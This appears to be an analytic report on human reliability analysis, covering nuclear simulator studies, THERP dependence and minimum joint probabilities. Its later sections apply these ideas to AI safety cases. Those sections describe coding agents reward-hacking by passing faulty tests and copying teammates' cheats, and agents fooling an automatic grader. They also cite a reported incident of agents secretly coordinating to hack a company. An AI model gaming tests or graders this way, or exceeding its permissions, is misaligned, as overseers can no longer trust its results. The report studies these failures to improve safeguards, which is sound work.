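### A machine shop and army aircraft

In Zimolong's experiment, published in 1992, 48 participants ran machines in a simulated factory. The machines needed periodic maintenance, and an error meant failing to shut one down before it broke. Zimolong varied whether participants earned money for good performance, whether they had a second urgent task, and how often the machines needed maintenance, which made twelve versions of the job. Zimolong worked out the THERP estimate, and a group of judges supplied the ratings for SLIM.

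Participants failed at an overall rate of 0.029. The SLIM estimate was 0.037. The THERP estimate was 0.016 if the analyst doubled the nominal value to allow for the conditions, and 0.024 if the analyst tripled it. All three estimates were within a factor of two of the observed rate. Most estimates in these studies could be much further off and still count as accurate. But each method was compared on only one overall rate, and one close result could be luck.

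The judges did worse when they had to say which versions of the job were hardest. Their ranking correlated only 0.38 with the actual one, where 1 would be a perfect match. A random ranking of twelve versions would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The judges expected the second task to matter most, but money and the frequency of maintenance both mattered more. THERP could not produce separate estimates for the twelve versions, because it didn't properly cover the conditions that Zimolong had varied.

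This is roughly the reverse of the ammonia exercise, in which the teams ranked the accidents similarly but disagreed about their frequencies. An analyst who estimates the overall error rate correctly may still recommend the wrong improvement, such as removing the second task when more frequent checks or a bonus would help more.

Boring and colleagues have two reservations about the experiment. The judges had no expertise in SLIM or in human reliability, so their poor ranking is weak evidence of what trained analysts could do. The definition of error is also questionable, because participants had some incentive to finish the parts they were working on before they stopped the machine. A participant who took that risk and failed had not necessarily made a mistake.

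In a 2005 study, Maguire's team tested whether HEART, a method from the nuclear industry, would work for aircraft crews. They used it to estimate how often crews would make errors in tasks such as landing and hovering, then compared the results with the US Army's safety database. The estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rates, but those rates were partly estimates themselves. Crews seldom report errors that don't lead to an incident, so the team adjusted the figures upwards. They also used the number of flights per year to estimate how often crews performed each task.

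A method with one favourable result in aviation may not work everywhere. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation published a report on assessing the errors people make when using computers. Many of the methods in use are older than computer interfaces, and earlier work for the British authorities had shown that they can perform poorly for such errors. Their tables describe people reading dials and turning switches, so analysts assessing a new kind of task have to decide which entry is equivalent.

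### Why Kirwan's results look better than Ispra's

Estimates at Ispra often differed by several orders of magnitude, while nearly three-quarters of those in Kirwan's study were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is partly because Kirwan's analysts had easier work. They received descriptions of particular errors, whereas the Ispra teams initially had to decide which errors to analyse. Kirwan's tasks were also mostly routine, like those in maintenance, where people apply a skill or follow a rule. The study left out tasks that require people to reason through an unfamiliar situation, and it did not cover crews diagnosing an accident.

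Error probabilities are easier to estimate for routine tasks because people do them often enough for someone to count the errors, the written procedure lists the steps, and THERP's tables mostly cover steps of this kind. For a diagnosis, the analyst has to predict what a crew will believe about the plant, and a single misleading instrument can change that. Boring and colleagues therefore caution against applying Kirwan's results to accident response, which often matters most in a PRA. An AI developer faces a similar difficulty if the record covers ordinary requests but the claim is about a rare catastrophe.

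Routine work can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ispra's valve-testing case was routine too. In the last phase of that case, the teams had a fully defined failure event, as Kirwan's analysts did, but their results still differed considerably. Kirwan's analysts had experience with the methods they used, which may have helped.

The two studies also reported their results differently. The spread at Ispra depends on the most extreme teams, and it tends to grow as more teams take part. Kirwan's 72% is the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate, so it doesn't show how far off the other 28% were. To see how much this matters, suppose analysts' estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the true rate, with 72% within a factor of ten of it. The standard deviation is then about 0.93 orders of magnitude. If fifteen of these analysts worked independently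 on one task, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates would average about 3.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1,600.

Real analysts share tables and assumptions, so their estimates would probably be closer together than this. Still, a group as accurate as Kirwan's could easily produce a spread like the one at Ispra. The two results are much less contradictory than they appear, and neither supports treating a single analyst's number as precise.

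### When a decision turns on a factor of three

A factor of ten matters only if it could move the estimate past the point where the decision would change. In the earlier broken-pipe example, raising the HEP tenfold brought the estimated frequency of core damage to once in a million years. If the plant's limit for this sequence were once in 100,000 years, the plant would be acceptable with either HEP, and nobody would need a better estimate.

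Suppose that a plant may keep its present alarm panel only if the HEP for a task is below 0.003, and an analyst estimates 0.001, a third of the limit. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, only about 39% of estimates are within a factor of three of the truth. With no other information about the task, there is about a 30% chance that the true HEP is over the limit. To be 95% sure that the true HEP is under the limit, the analyst would need an estimate of roughly 0.00009, which is about 33 times lower than the limit.

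The exact figures depend on the assumption that analysts are as likely to guess too high as too low. A method that tends to overestimate HEPs, as JHEDI did relative to the other two, needs a smaller margin, but a plant that relies on it may spend money fixing tasks that were already safe enough.

Kirwan's analysts could not reliably tell which of their own estimates were poor, so they could not rely on their own judgment to add a large margin only where it was needed. The overlap between their perceived and actual accuracy was only 23%, and they were overconfident about as often as underconfident.

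## The US simulator study of teams using the same method

In the Halden experiment, teams of analysts estimated how likely crews were to fail in simulated emergencies, but with one exception, only one team used each method. So when a SPAR-H team and an ATHEANA team disagreed about an event, the disagreement might have come from the methods or from the people. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a second experiment, at an American nuclear plant, in which at least two teams used each method.

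### Separating the method from the analyst

Of the nine teams that took part, two used ASEP, two used SPAR-H and two used ATHEANA. The other three combined CBDT with a time-reliability curve. Two of them used EPRI's software, which takes the higher of the CBDT and HCR/ORE results, while the third added its CBDT result to one from THERP's curve.

Two teams using ASEP have the same tables and rules, so any disagreement must come from how they used them. If both teams make the same mistake, the method is a more likely cause. Each team also had to say which conditions would affect the crews most and predict how the crews would behave, so the organisers could compare the teams' reasoning as well as their HEPs.

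The design is less useful for comparing methods. Each team used only one, so a difference in results between the ASEP and SPAR-H teams could come from differences between the people on them.

At Halden the teams had worked from documents and written answers, and some felt this had limited their analysis. In the US study each team spent two days at the plant, watched a crew in an unrelated training exercise, and held two two-hour interviews with different trainers. The people who summarised the teams' predictions did not see the crews' results until they had finished, and those who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions.

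### What the crews faced

Four crews from the plant, each with five licensed operators, went through three emergencies in its training simulator. The organisers had defined five failure events and tied the time limits to the state of the plant, not to trainers' expectations.

| Failure event | What the crew had to do | Time limit | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost feedwater, manual shutdown | Start an alternative form of cooling | 45 minutes | 0 of 4 |
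| Lost feedwater, automatic shutdown | The same | 13 minutes | No data |
| Hidden tube rupture | Isolate the steam generator and control the pressure | 40 minutes | 3 of 4 |
| Pump seals | Stop the reactor coolant pumps and start a backup pump | About 7 to 9 minutes | 4 of 4 |
| Plain tube rupture | Isolate the steam generator and control the pressure | 2 to 3 hours | 0 of 3 |

In the first emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply. One backup pump seemed to be delivering water, but an open valve was diverting it, and the control room had no indicator for that valve. The crews had to realise that the flow reading was misleading. They had 45 minutes if they shut the reactor down by hand, but only 13 if they waited for an automatic shutdown. All four crews shut it down by hand within a minute, so none faced the 13-minute limit, although the HRA teams had estimated an HEP for it.

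After a crew restored water flow to a steam generator, a tube ruptured inside it. The incoming water hid the leak at first, and the usual radiation alarms did not go off. Three crews missed the 40-minute limit, although two of them still prevented the steam release the limit was meant to avoid.

In the second emergency, the pumps that circulate water through the reactor lost their seal cooling. An unrelated electrical failure had just set off many alarms, and the crews took several minutes to notice the loss of cooling. None of them started the backup pump. The third emergency was a tube rupture with no complications, which one crew missed because of a simulator fault.

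### How far apart the estimates were

For most events, the highest of the nine estimates was roughly 10 to 30 times the lowest. Estimates from teams using the same method usually differed by a factor of about ten or less.

The teams' estimates varied most for the plain tube rupture. Every team rated it the easiest event, but their estimates spanned about three orders of magnitude, mainly because one SPAR-H team and one ATHEANA team gave much lower figures than the rest. Forester and colleagues had expected the least disagreement on the easiest event. They suggested that analysts may not agree on the baseline HEP for a crew working under good conditions.

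The ATHEANA team with the low figure had simulated how long crews would take and counted how often they ran out of time. For some events the simulated crews always had enough time, which implied a zero probability of failure. The team therefore added a small probability of failure for "unexplained reasons", but did not show how it had chosen the number. Crews had two to three hours available in the plain rupture, so the estimate for that event probably depended on such an added probability. The same problem could affect many events in a PRA, because PRA events are often easier than the ones in this experiment.

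The crews' results can't show which estimate was right. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with human error probabilities from about 0.0006 to 0.44, a range nearly as wide as the spread of the teams' estimates.

The teams agreed much more closely on the loss of feedwater with an automatic shutdown. Eight of the nine estimates were well within a factor of ten of each other, and the two ATHEANA teams gave the same figure. This was the only event that no crew faced, so nobody knows whether the estimates were right.

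Teams tended to underestimate the difficult events, both in this study and at Halden. All four crews failed to protect the pump seals, which suggests an HEP of at least 0.64, allowing for the small number of crews. The ASEP teams gave 1.0 and 0.6, while the estimates from the other methods appeared too low. Several teams also underestimated the hidden rupture. The ATHEANA team that ran the simulations spent 250 hours on its analysis and gave figures below 0.1 for both events. Both ATHEANA teams had identified many of the problems the crews later had, but they found it hard to judge how much those problems would raise the HEP.

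### Two teams using ASEP

The two teams using ASEP ranked the events in much the same order, but Team 1's estimates were consistently higher. For the loss of feedwater with an automatic shutdown, Team 1 gave an HEP of 1.0 and Team 2 gave 0.05. Team 1 expected the crew to work through several other procedures before reaching the right one, which would leave no time for diagnosis. Team 2 thought training would lead the crew straight to the right procedure, leaving five minutes for diagnosis. ASEP's standard curve gives an HEP of 0.2 for that time, but Team 2 used the lower curve because its interviews suggested operators would know what to do. Team 1 had heard the same thing but decided not to count it because the emergency was so difficult.

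The same disagreement about procedures affected the version with a manual shutdown. Team 1 allowed 23 minutes for diagnosis and got a probability of 0.0133. Team 2 allowed 36 minutes, for which the standard curve gives 0.0005. Team 2 then switched to the lower curve and got 0.00004, more than 300 times lower than Team 1's figure. The crews started the alternative cooling 10 to 17 minutes after the shutdown and never entered some of the procedures Team 1 had included.

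Team 1's caution made its estimate more accurate for the hidden tube rupture. The team recognised that the crew would still be dealing with the lost feedwater when the tube broke, so it allowed only five minutes for diagnosis. Team 2 treated the rupture as a separate emergency, allowed 25 to 30 minutes, and gave an HEP about a tenth of Team 1's. In the simulator, three of the four crews were too late.

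For the plain tube rupture, the teams agreed that the crew would recognise it easily and that the main risk was a mistake in carrying out the response. Team 1's HEP was still about seven times Team 2's (0.0275 against 0.004). ASEP lets analysts choose how to estimate the chance of such a mistake. Team 2 took one value from ASEP's table for all the steps together, while Team 1 used THERP and estimated each step separately. ASEP's values are supposed to be more pessimistic than THERP's, but Team 1 seems to have reached a higher total because it counted more steps.

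### Two teams using SPAR-H

SPAR-H Team 1 rated each event as a whole. Team 2 drew trees of the points where a crew could go wrong, rated each subtask separately and added up the results. The SPAR-H manual allows both approaches.

Team 2's analysis gave a better picture of how the crews might fail, partly because one member had experience in nuclear operations, but its HEPs barely distinguished the difficult events from the easy one. For diagnosing the plain tube rupture, Team 2 gave complexity the highest multiplier, 5, and rated the time as normal, a multiplier of 1, although it had noted that the crew would have plenty of time. Team 1 used a multiplier of 0.1 for each factor. These ratings alone would make Team 2's HEP for diagnosis 500 times Team 1's (5 versus 0.01). Forester and colleagues could not see a good reason for Team 2's ratings, since crews often practise this emergency.

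The teams also disagreed about which factor covered the misleading flow reading in the first emergency. Team 1 counted it as complexity, which has a maximum multiplier of 5. Team 2 counted it as a misleading instrument, under the human-machine interface, where the multiplier can be as high as 50. For the hidden tube rupture, Team 1 blamed the interface and multiplied by 10, while Team 2 rated the interface as normal because the instruments were working properly. In both cases the teams understood the problem in much the same way, but SPAR-H's factors overlap and its guidance is unclear about which one to use.

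### Agreement for different reasons

Teams with similar final HEPs sometimes disagreed about whether the crew was more likely to fail at diagnosis or at carrying out the response. Comparing only the final HEPs would therefore have made the teams look more consistent than they were.

The two ASEP teams gave similar estimates for the pump seals, 1.0 and 0.6, but disagreed about the crews' training, so the estimates are not good independent confirmation of each other. Team 1 concluded from its interviews that the training was inadequate and counted this among the main reasons the crews would fail, while Team 2 believed the training would help them. For the hidden rupture, some of the teams' differences partly cancelled out. Team 1 allowed much less time for diagnosis than Team 2, but used ASEP's lower curve where Team 2 used the upper one.

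Some teams using CBDT also named the right factor for the wrong reason. They predicted that the written procedures would cause trouble because of their wording, such as steps containing "not" or "and/or". The procedures did cause trouble, but mostly because crews could not get through them fast enough or had to finish one procedure before starting the one they needed.

Suppose two hypothetical teams both estimate an HEP of 0.1, but one assigns 0.09 to diagnosis and 0.01 to the response, while the other does the reverse. The plant then installs a clearer alarm that makes misdiagnosis ten times less likely. The first team's estimate falls to 0.019, but the second team's falls only to 0.091. The teams now disagree about how safe the plant is and whether the alarm was worth buying, even though their original estimates matched.

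Two reviewers of an AI safety case could likewise agree on a failure probability, one because the model seems unable to cause the harm and the other because monitoring would catch it. They would no longer agree if the developer changed the monitoring.

When the teams' reasons conflict, at least one team has misunderstood the situation, and the closeness of the totals is partly luck. Forester and colleagues suspected that this explained some of the agreement in their results. Matching reasons would be better evidence than matching totals, unless the reasons came from a shared source. For example, most teams gave similar probabilities for carrying out the response in the two easier events, perhaps partly because they took their numbers from THERP or methods based on it.

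### Why teams using the same method diverged

Forester and colleagues traced the disagreements to the methods, to the analysts and to the interaction between the two.

The methods left important steps to the teams' judgment, especially how to divide a task and how to estimate the time it takes. For the plain tube rupture, one team using CBDT assessed 14 steps in the response and another assessed two. Time estimates had an even greater effect when the crew was short of time. For the pump seals, changing one time estimate from 7 to 9 minutes raised the HEP from 0.01 to 1. Teams often added up how long the steps should take without allowing for distractions or other work. None of the methods had complete guidance for complicated emergencies, so teams that wanted to analyse them properly had to decide what to include.

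The analysts differed in how cautious they were and in what they learned from the trainers. One CBDT team considered whether the crew would notice and correct a misdiagnosis. The other two left this possibility out, which raised their estimates for the plain tube rupture even though the crew would have hours to notice a mistake.

The interviews about the pump seals show how much the teams' questions mattered. One team arrived with little analysis of its own and gave a low HEP after an instructor said the task would be easy and crews would finish it in time. An instructor also convinced a second team, which had prepared in detail. A third team asked the instructors to talk through the procedures step by step and concluded that crews would have more trouble. All four crews failed the task. The instructors had not seen the scenarios in advance, so they may have struggled to spot the complications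 during an interview. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, suggest that instructors' opinions may differ more as emergencies become more complex.

The teams also differed in whether they checked that their HEPs made sense. A check might have led SPAR-H Team 2 to question its high estimate for the plain rupture. But one ATHEANA team had expected the hidden rupture to be harder than the pump seals, and when its calculation gave the opposite order, the team kept the numbers and revised its expectation. The crews' results supported the calculated order. Even so, a check is of limited use if analysts trust the calculation whenever they are unsure.

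The **interaction** between method and analyst caused problems when a team noticed something that its method did not clearly account for. Analysts using CBDT must answer whether the crew's indications are accurate. In the hidden tube rupture, the instruments worked but did not reveal the leak. One team answered yes, which added almost nothing to its HEP, and another answered no, which added 0.06. Analysts must also rate the workload as high or low. For the same event, one team chose high, one chose low, and the third invented a medium level.

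The boundaries between these causes are loose. Forester and colleagues attribute differences in the choice between ASEP's and THERP's values for the response to the analysts, but the ASEP teams could choose differently only because the method permits both. If the method had prescribed one, that source of disagreement would have disappeared, though the prescribed value might still have been wrong.

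Detailed analyses generally gave the teams a better understanding of what the crews would face, but Forester and colleagues found no clear sign that this led to more accurate HEPs. The teams still had to convert what they had learned into a multiplier, a branch of a tree or a judgement, and the methods gave little guidance on how to do so.

### Why the study cannot rank the methods

Estimates from teams using the same method were closer together for ASEP, ATHEANA and CBDT than for SPAR-H. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), a companion paper on both simulator studies, cautions that two or three teams per method are too few to give conclusive evidence of consistency or accuracy.

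Suppose two methods are equally consistent, and a pair of teams uses each one to estimate the probability of the same event. If the teams' errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 41% chance that one pair's estimates will be at least three times as far apart as the other's, measured in orders of magnitude. Using five events in the experiment reduces the influence of chance, but the same teams analysed all five, so one unusually cautious team may affect every comparison.

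CBDT's good result also depends on excluding one team's estimate. That team gave a very low HEP for the hidden tube rupture because it had misunderstood the definition of the event. Excluding the estimate is reasonable when judging how well CBDT's decision trees work, but less so when judging how much to trust an estimate from a working plant, where analysts can also misunderstand definitions.

ASEP's apparent accuracy on the pump seals is also weak evidence. Team 1 predicted certain failure for that event and for the lost feedwater with an automatic shutdown. A pessimistic team will look accurate on any event where every crew fails, and the experiment had only one such event. More crews would have improved the estimates of the true HEPs, but testing whether SPAR-H users really disagree more than others would have required more teams.

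### Why the estimates were closer than at Halden

Except for the plain tube rupture, the teams' estimates varied less than those at Halden. The companion paper reports a Halden spread of 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude for tube ruptures, even after removing the highest and lowest estimate for each event. The Halden spread for lost-feedwater emergencies, measured the same way, was only about one order of magnitude, so the improvement is less clear for those emergencies.

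The plant visit may have helped, since the teams could see the control room and ask about the crews' training. Among the CBDT teams, those that did more thorough interviews produced HEPs closer to the crews' results. But the visits also added a source of disagreement, because the teams met different trainers, asked different questions and drew different conclusions from the answers.

Another possible explanation is that the analysts understood American crews better than the European ones at Halden. Forester and colleagues found no strong evidence for this, and the crews' performance varied to a similar degree in both experiments.

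The analysts may also have learned from the earlier study. Some had taken part in it, and most knew its results. For example, every team's estimates now covered diagnosis, which some teams had left out at Halden. Because the visits, the crews and the analysts' experience all changed at once, the results cannot show how much each contributed. If learning was the main reason, analysts who have never had their estimates compared with real crews may disagree more than these nine teams did.

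## Failures that are not independent

If two reviewers each miss 1% of dangerous errors, and their misses are independent, only 1 error in 10,000 gets past both. A third such reviewer would make it 1 in a million. Three ordinary safeguards can then seem to support a claim that would be hard to test directly.

The multiplication works only if the second reviewer is no worse at catching the errors that the first one missed. The general formula for two failures, A and B, is

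P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If the failures are independent, the last term is simply B's usual failure rate.

Two reviewers' failures can be correlated even if neither reviewer influences the other. Suppose 2% of errors are well disguised, and each reviewer misses half of those and catches everything else. Each reviewer then misses 1% of all errors, but both miss 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 of them, or 1 in 200. That is fifty times the 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the correlation.

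### THERP's five levels of dependence

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study allowed for such links, which it called "coupling", and Swain later developed the idea into THERP's dependence model. Hamza's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, sets out the formulas. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between two successive tasks, then replaces the second task's usual HEP, *P*, with a higher one that applies if the first task has failed. The table applies the formulas to checks that each fail 1% of the time.

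| Dependence | HEP for the next check after a failure | Value if *P* = 0.01 | Two checks both fail | Three checks all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *P* | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*P*)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 0.000035 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*P*)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 0.00023 |
| High | (1 + *P*)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.0026 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Low dependence is equivalent to a 1 in 20 chance that the first failure makes the second certain, with the two otherwise independent. Moderate and high dependence raise that chance to 1 in 7 and 1 in 2. The second check's HEP after a first failure therefore can't fall below about 0.05, 0.14 or 0.5 respectively, however good the check is. Suppose two checks each fail 1% of the time, and a plant improves the second so that it fails 0.1% of the time. The chance that both fail drops tenfold under independence, but only from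 0.0006 to 0.0005 under low dependence.

Hamza's examples show how analysts choose a level of dependence. Reading the same displays at well-separated times can count as zero dependence. Low dependence is the default when the analyst can't be sure of zero, and it suits new colleagues who don't yet trust each other enough to skip a proper check. Dependence may be low when a supervisor checks an operator but high when an operator checks a supervisor, because people avoid questioning their superiors under stress. Dependence is complete if a badly calibrated instrument makes the next action impossible.

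THERP's developers chose the numbers 20, 7 and 2 by judgement, and analysts also use judgement to choose the level of dependence. If the second task has an HEP of 0.001, moving from zero to low dependence raises that HEP about fiftyfold. Two analysts can therefore agree on every individual HEP but disagree widely about the chance of several failures happening together.

### Crews that failed, then succeeded

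The pessimistic predictions for the Halden crews that missed their first deadline for alternative cooling were based on THERP's model, the standard one. The procedure required crews to start the cooling when the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the gauges had failed and would never show such a low level. Crews had to notice this while also following the procedure's steps for trying to restore the normal water supply. Seven of the ten crews had not started the cooling when the steam generators ran dry.

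Those seven crews had another 25 minutes before the core would be damaged. Many HRA teams had expected the second deadline to be harder to meet than the first, but all seven crews met it. The NRC researchers report that the crews started the cooling between 4 and 24 minutes after the steam generators ran dry, so one crew had only a minute to spare.

Seven successes count against high dependence. If each crew had at least a 50% chance of failing again, all seven would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. The result is only weak evidence about lower levels of dependence, because all seven crews would succeed about a third of the time if each had a 1 in 7 chance of failing, and about 70% of the time if each had a 1 in 20 chance.

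The crews did better partly because they had more time and partly because their situation had changed. On the trend displays, the faulty gauges now showed flat lines at different levels, which made it much easier to see that they had failed. Some crews also no longer had the competing task of restoring the water supply, because the pump they needed had stopped.

THERP describes negative dependence, in which a first failure makes a second less likely, but its formulas cover only cases where the first failure makes the second more likely. The NRC researchers were not sure that the seven crews were an example of negative dependence. Missing the first deadline did not in itself help them, and every crew that faced the second deadline had missed the first, so there were no other crews to compare them with.

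One of the three crews that met the first deadline did so because of its own mistake. It had trouble lowering the pressure in the steam generators as the procedure required, and the pressure in the reactor rose. High reactor pressure was the procedure's other signal to start the alternative cooling, so the crew started it in time.

A first failure can therefore make a second more or less likely, depending largely on what the crew learns after the first. If the gauges had continued to show believable levels, the same misunderstanding might have lasted through the second deadline. The NRC researchers criticised the usual practice of judging dependence from fixed features, such as whether the same crew performs both tasks in the same place. Under the dependence model in the NRC's newer IDHEAS method, analysts first identify how one failure changes the context of those that follow.

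### Setting a minimum

Even with some allowance for dependence, a long series of operator errors can have a tiny calculated probability. Three independent errors, each with an HEP of 0.001, have a combined probability of 1 in a billion. NRC guidance suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in an accident sequence should not go below about 1 in 100,000 without a justification. The reason given is that analysts can rarely rule out every event that could cause all the failures at once, such as a heart attack.

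*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) describes how this suggestion spread through the industry. Later guidance sometimes lowered the minimum to 1 in a million. Many analysts treated the minimum as an absolute limit, although it may originally have been meant to prompt them to look for dependence they had missed.

There are good reasons for a minimum. The quality of dependence analysis varies across the industry, and PRA software discards sequences below a certain frequency, so an analyst who wrongly assumes independence can cause the software to discard an important sequence. The methods also leave out many shared causes, such as illness, poor maintenance and a crew's persistent misunderstanding of the plant. Presley and colleagues cite a review of 35 operating events, most of which involved 6 to 12 small failures that would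 not have mattered individually.

But a minimum can distort the results. Suppose a heart attack with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would defeat two different combinations of operator actions. If the analyst applies the minimum to each combination separately, the model adds the two and counts the same heart attack twice. A minimum also gives the same value to a sequence with two chances of recovery and one with five, which hides the benefit of the extra chances. And plant staff can't learn from it what to fix. If the minimum is close to the limit for an acceptable risk, whether the plant passes may depend on a largely arbitrary number.

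Both sides accept that shared causes exist and mainly dispute how to represent them. In 2025, EPRI published a method that adds each plausible shared cause to the PRA as a separate event, as analysts already do for a single cause that disables several pumps (described in Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026, *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*). The method keeps a minimum, but as one event connected to almost all the operator actions, which should prevent the double counting. Peer reviewers found no fundamental flaw in April 2026, but they wanted better documentation of how analysts identify groups of actions that could fail together.

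The analyst still has to estimate how likely the shared cause is. Thornsbury and colleagues do this in two ways for seven actions that protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps. The first is to take the lowest probability of a wrong decision among the seven, 0.00014. The second is to search CBDT's list of reasons for error for any that could defeat all seven actions. They find none of importance, so they use a default of 0.0005 for a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem.

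One reason given for dismissing the listed causes is that the seal alarms are so clear that a crew would almost certainly notice them, even under a high workload. Yet in the US simulator study, all four crews were slow to notice the seal problem among other alarms. This suggests that an analyst can dismiss a shared cause too easily, though it doesn't disprove the estimate, because the study involved a different plant and a shorter deadline than most of the seven actions have. Thornsbury and colleagues themselves mention a fire at the H.B. Robinson plant during which the crew overlooked seal cooling.

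### Mistakes that language models share

AI developers often use one language model to check another, and may hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models gave the same answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

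When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

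Choosing a model from another company helped only a little. On the first set, after adjusting for accuracy, pairs of models from the same developer agreed on about two percentage points more of their shared errors than other pairs did. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. If that pattern continues, upgrading both a model and its checker could reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

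A safety case needs the rate at which two models fail together, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show it. Two models could rarely be wrong on the same question but choose the same wrong answer whenever they were. The result is still a problem for any safeguard that treats agreement as a sign of correctness. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Graders therefore overrated less accurate models, especially those from the grader's own developer.

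### Cheating that spreads between agents

Kim and colleagues' models answered separately, but AI agents that work together can also affect each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the agent could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

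Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid wrote the record and varied the number of accepted cheats in it. Going from none to one raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

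The model that cheated most showed stronger dependence than THERP's "high dependence" level, which would raise a usual failure rate of 7% to about 54% after a first failure. Three agents working independently at the 7% rate would all cheat about 1 time in 2,900. If the second and third each cheated 94% of the time after the first one's cheat was accepted, all three would cheat about 1 time in 16.

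Cheating also spread when the record did not show that the code had been accepted. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this gap may have other causes. For example, honest agents in some networks posted warnings, which would have reduced cheating by both an agent and its neighbours. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

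As with the Halden crews, later information could weaken the dependence. In teams where one agent had cheated and the record did not show whether the cheat was accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. After a cheat had been accepted, warnings worked much less well, and 82% of agents still cheated.

Replacing the agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely than others to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). EPRI's method similarly treats a change of crew as a reason to consider two human failures independent.

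Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with a single faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work. But such cheating has also started and spread without a planted example. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working on 71 open problems. After the group had correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to pass the grader on the other 34.

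### Counting copies as separate safeguards

Suppose a developer's safety case relies on three copies of one model. The first should refuse a harmful request, the second should block the answer if the first complies, and the third should notice the problem in the logs. Each fails 1% of the time when tested alone. Multiplying gives a 1 in a million chance that all three fail, but THERP's formula for high dependence gives about 1 in 400. If every disguised request that fools one copy also fools the other two, the chance is 1 in 100, the same as with one copy.

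A copy of a model can still be a useful check on other copies. In one of Vaid's experiments, the reviewer was the same model as the workers and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The model could recognise cheating when reviewing code, even though it often cheated when writing it. Assuming complete dependence between every pair of copies would therefore sometimes be too pessimistic.

In the same experiment, the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the workers who saw them also cheated. A safety case that gave the reviewer's failure rate as 1 in 172 would be correct about the reviewer but would leave out the cheats' effect on the other agents.

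A developer can measure how much a second safeguard adds by testing it on the cases that got past the first. Suppose the second safeguard is a copy of the first, and each on its own lets through 100 of 10,000 harmful requests. If their failures were independent, about one of the 100 requests that got past the first would also get past the second, for a combined failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If 40 of them do, the combined rate is 1 in 250.

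Such a test has to include whatever information the agents will share in use. An agent that cheats 7% of the time when working alone may behave quite differently after reading its teammates' work. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that safety properties often do not carry over from single agents to groups. In one of the incidents behind this warning, OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

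A developer can also follow EPRI's example and state the shared cause separately. If *c* is the probability of something that would defeat every safeguard at once, and *n* safeguards each fail independently with probability *p* the rest of the time, the chance that all of them fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ.

With *p* at 1% and *c* at 1 in 10,000, three safeguards give a total of about 0.000101. A fourth would lower it by only about 1%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from *c*. The developer would gain more from finding out what could defeat all the safeguards at once, and from replacing one copy with a check that works differently.

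## How well expert estimates of probability perform

Developers have no record of events that defeated all of an AI system's safeguards at once, so they can't estimate the probability of one by counting past cases. The usual solution is expert elicitation, which ATHEANA teams use to get human error probabilities (HEPs) from operators and trainers. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that AI risk models will have to rely heavily on elicitation at first. Many of the feared events have never happened, and most tests measure what a model can do, so somebody has to judge how much harm people would do with it.

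Eliciting estimates from experts can take a great deal of work. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for a 1990 NRC study of severe accidents at five nuclear plants. Fewer experts are available to assess AI risks. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reported a general shortage of experts, especially people who understand both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur.

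### Ways of questioning a panel

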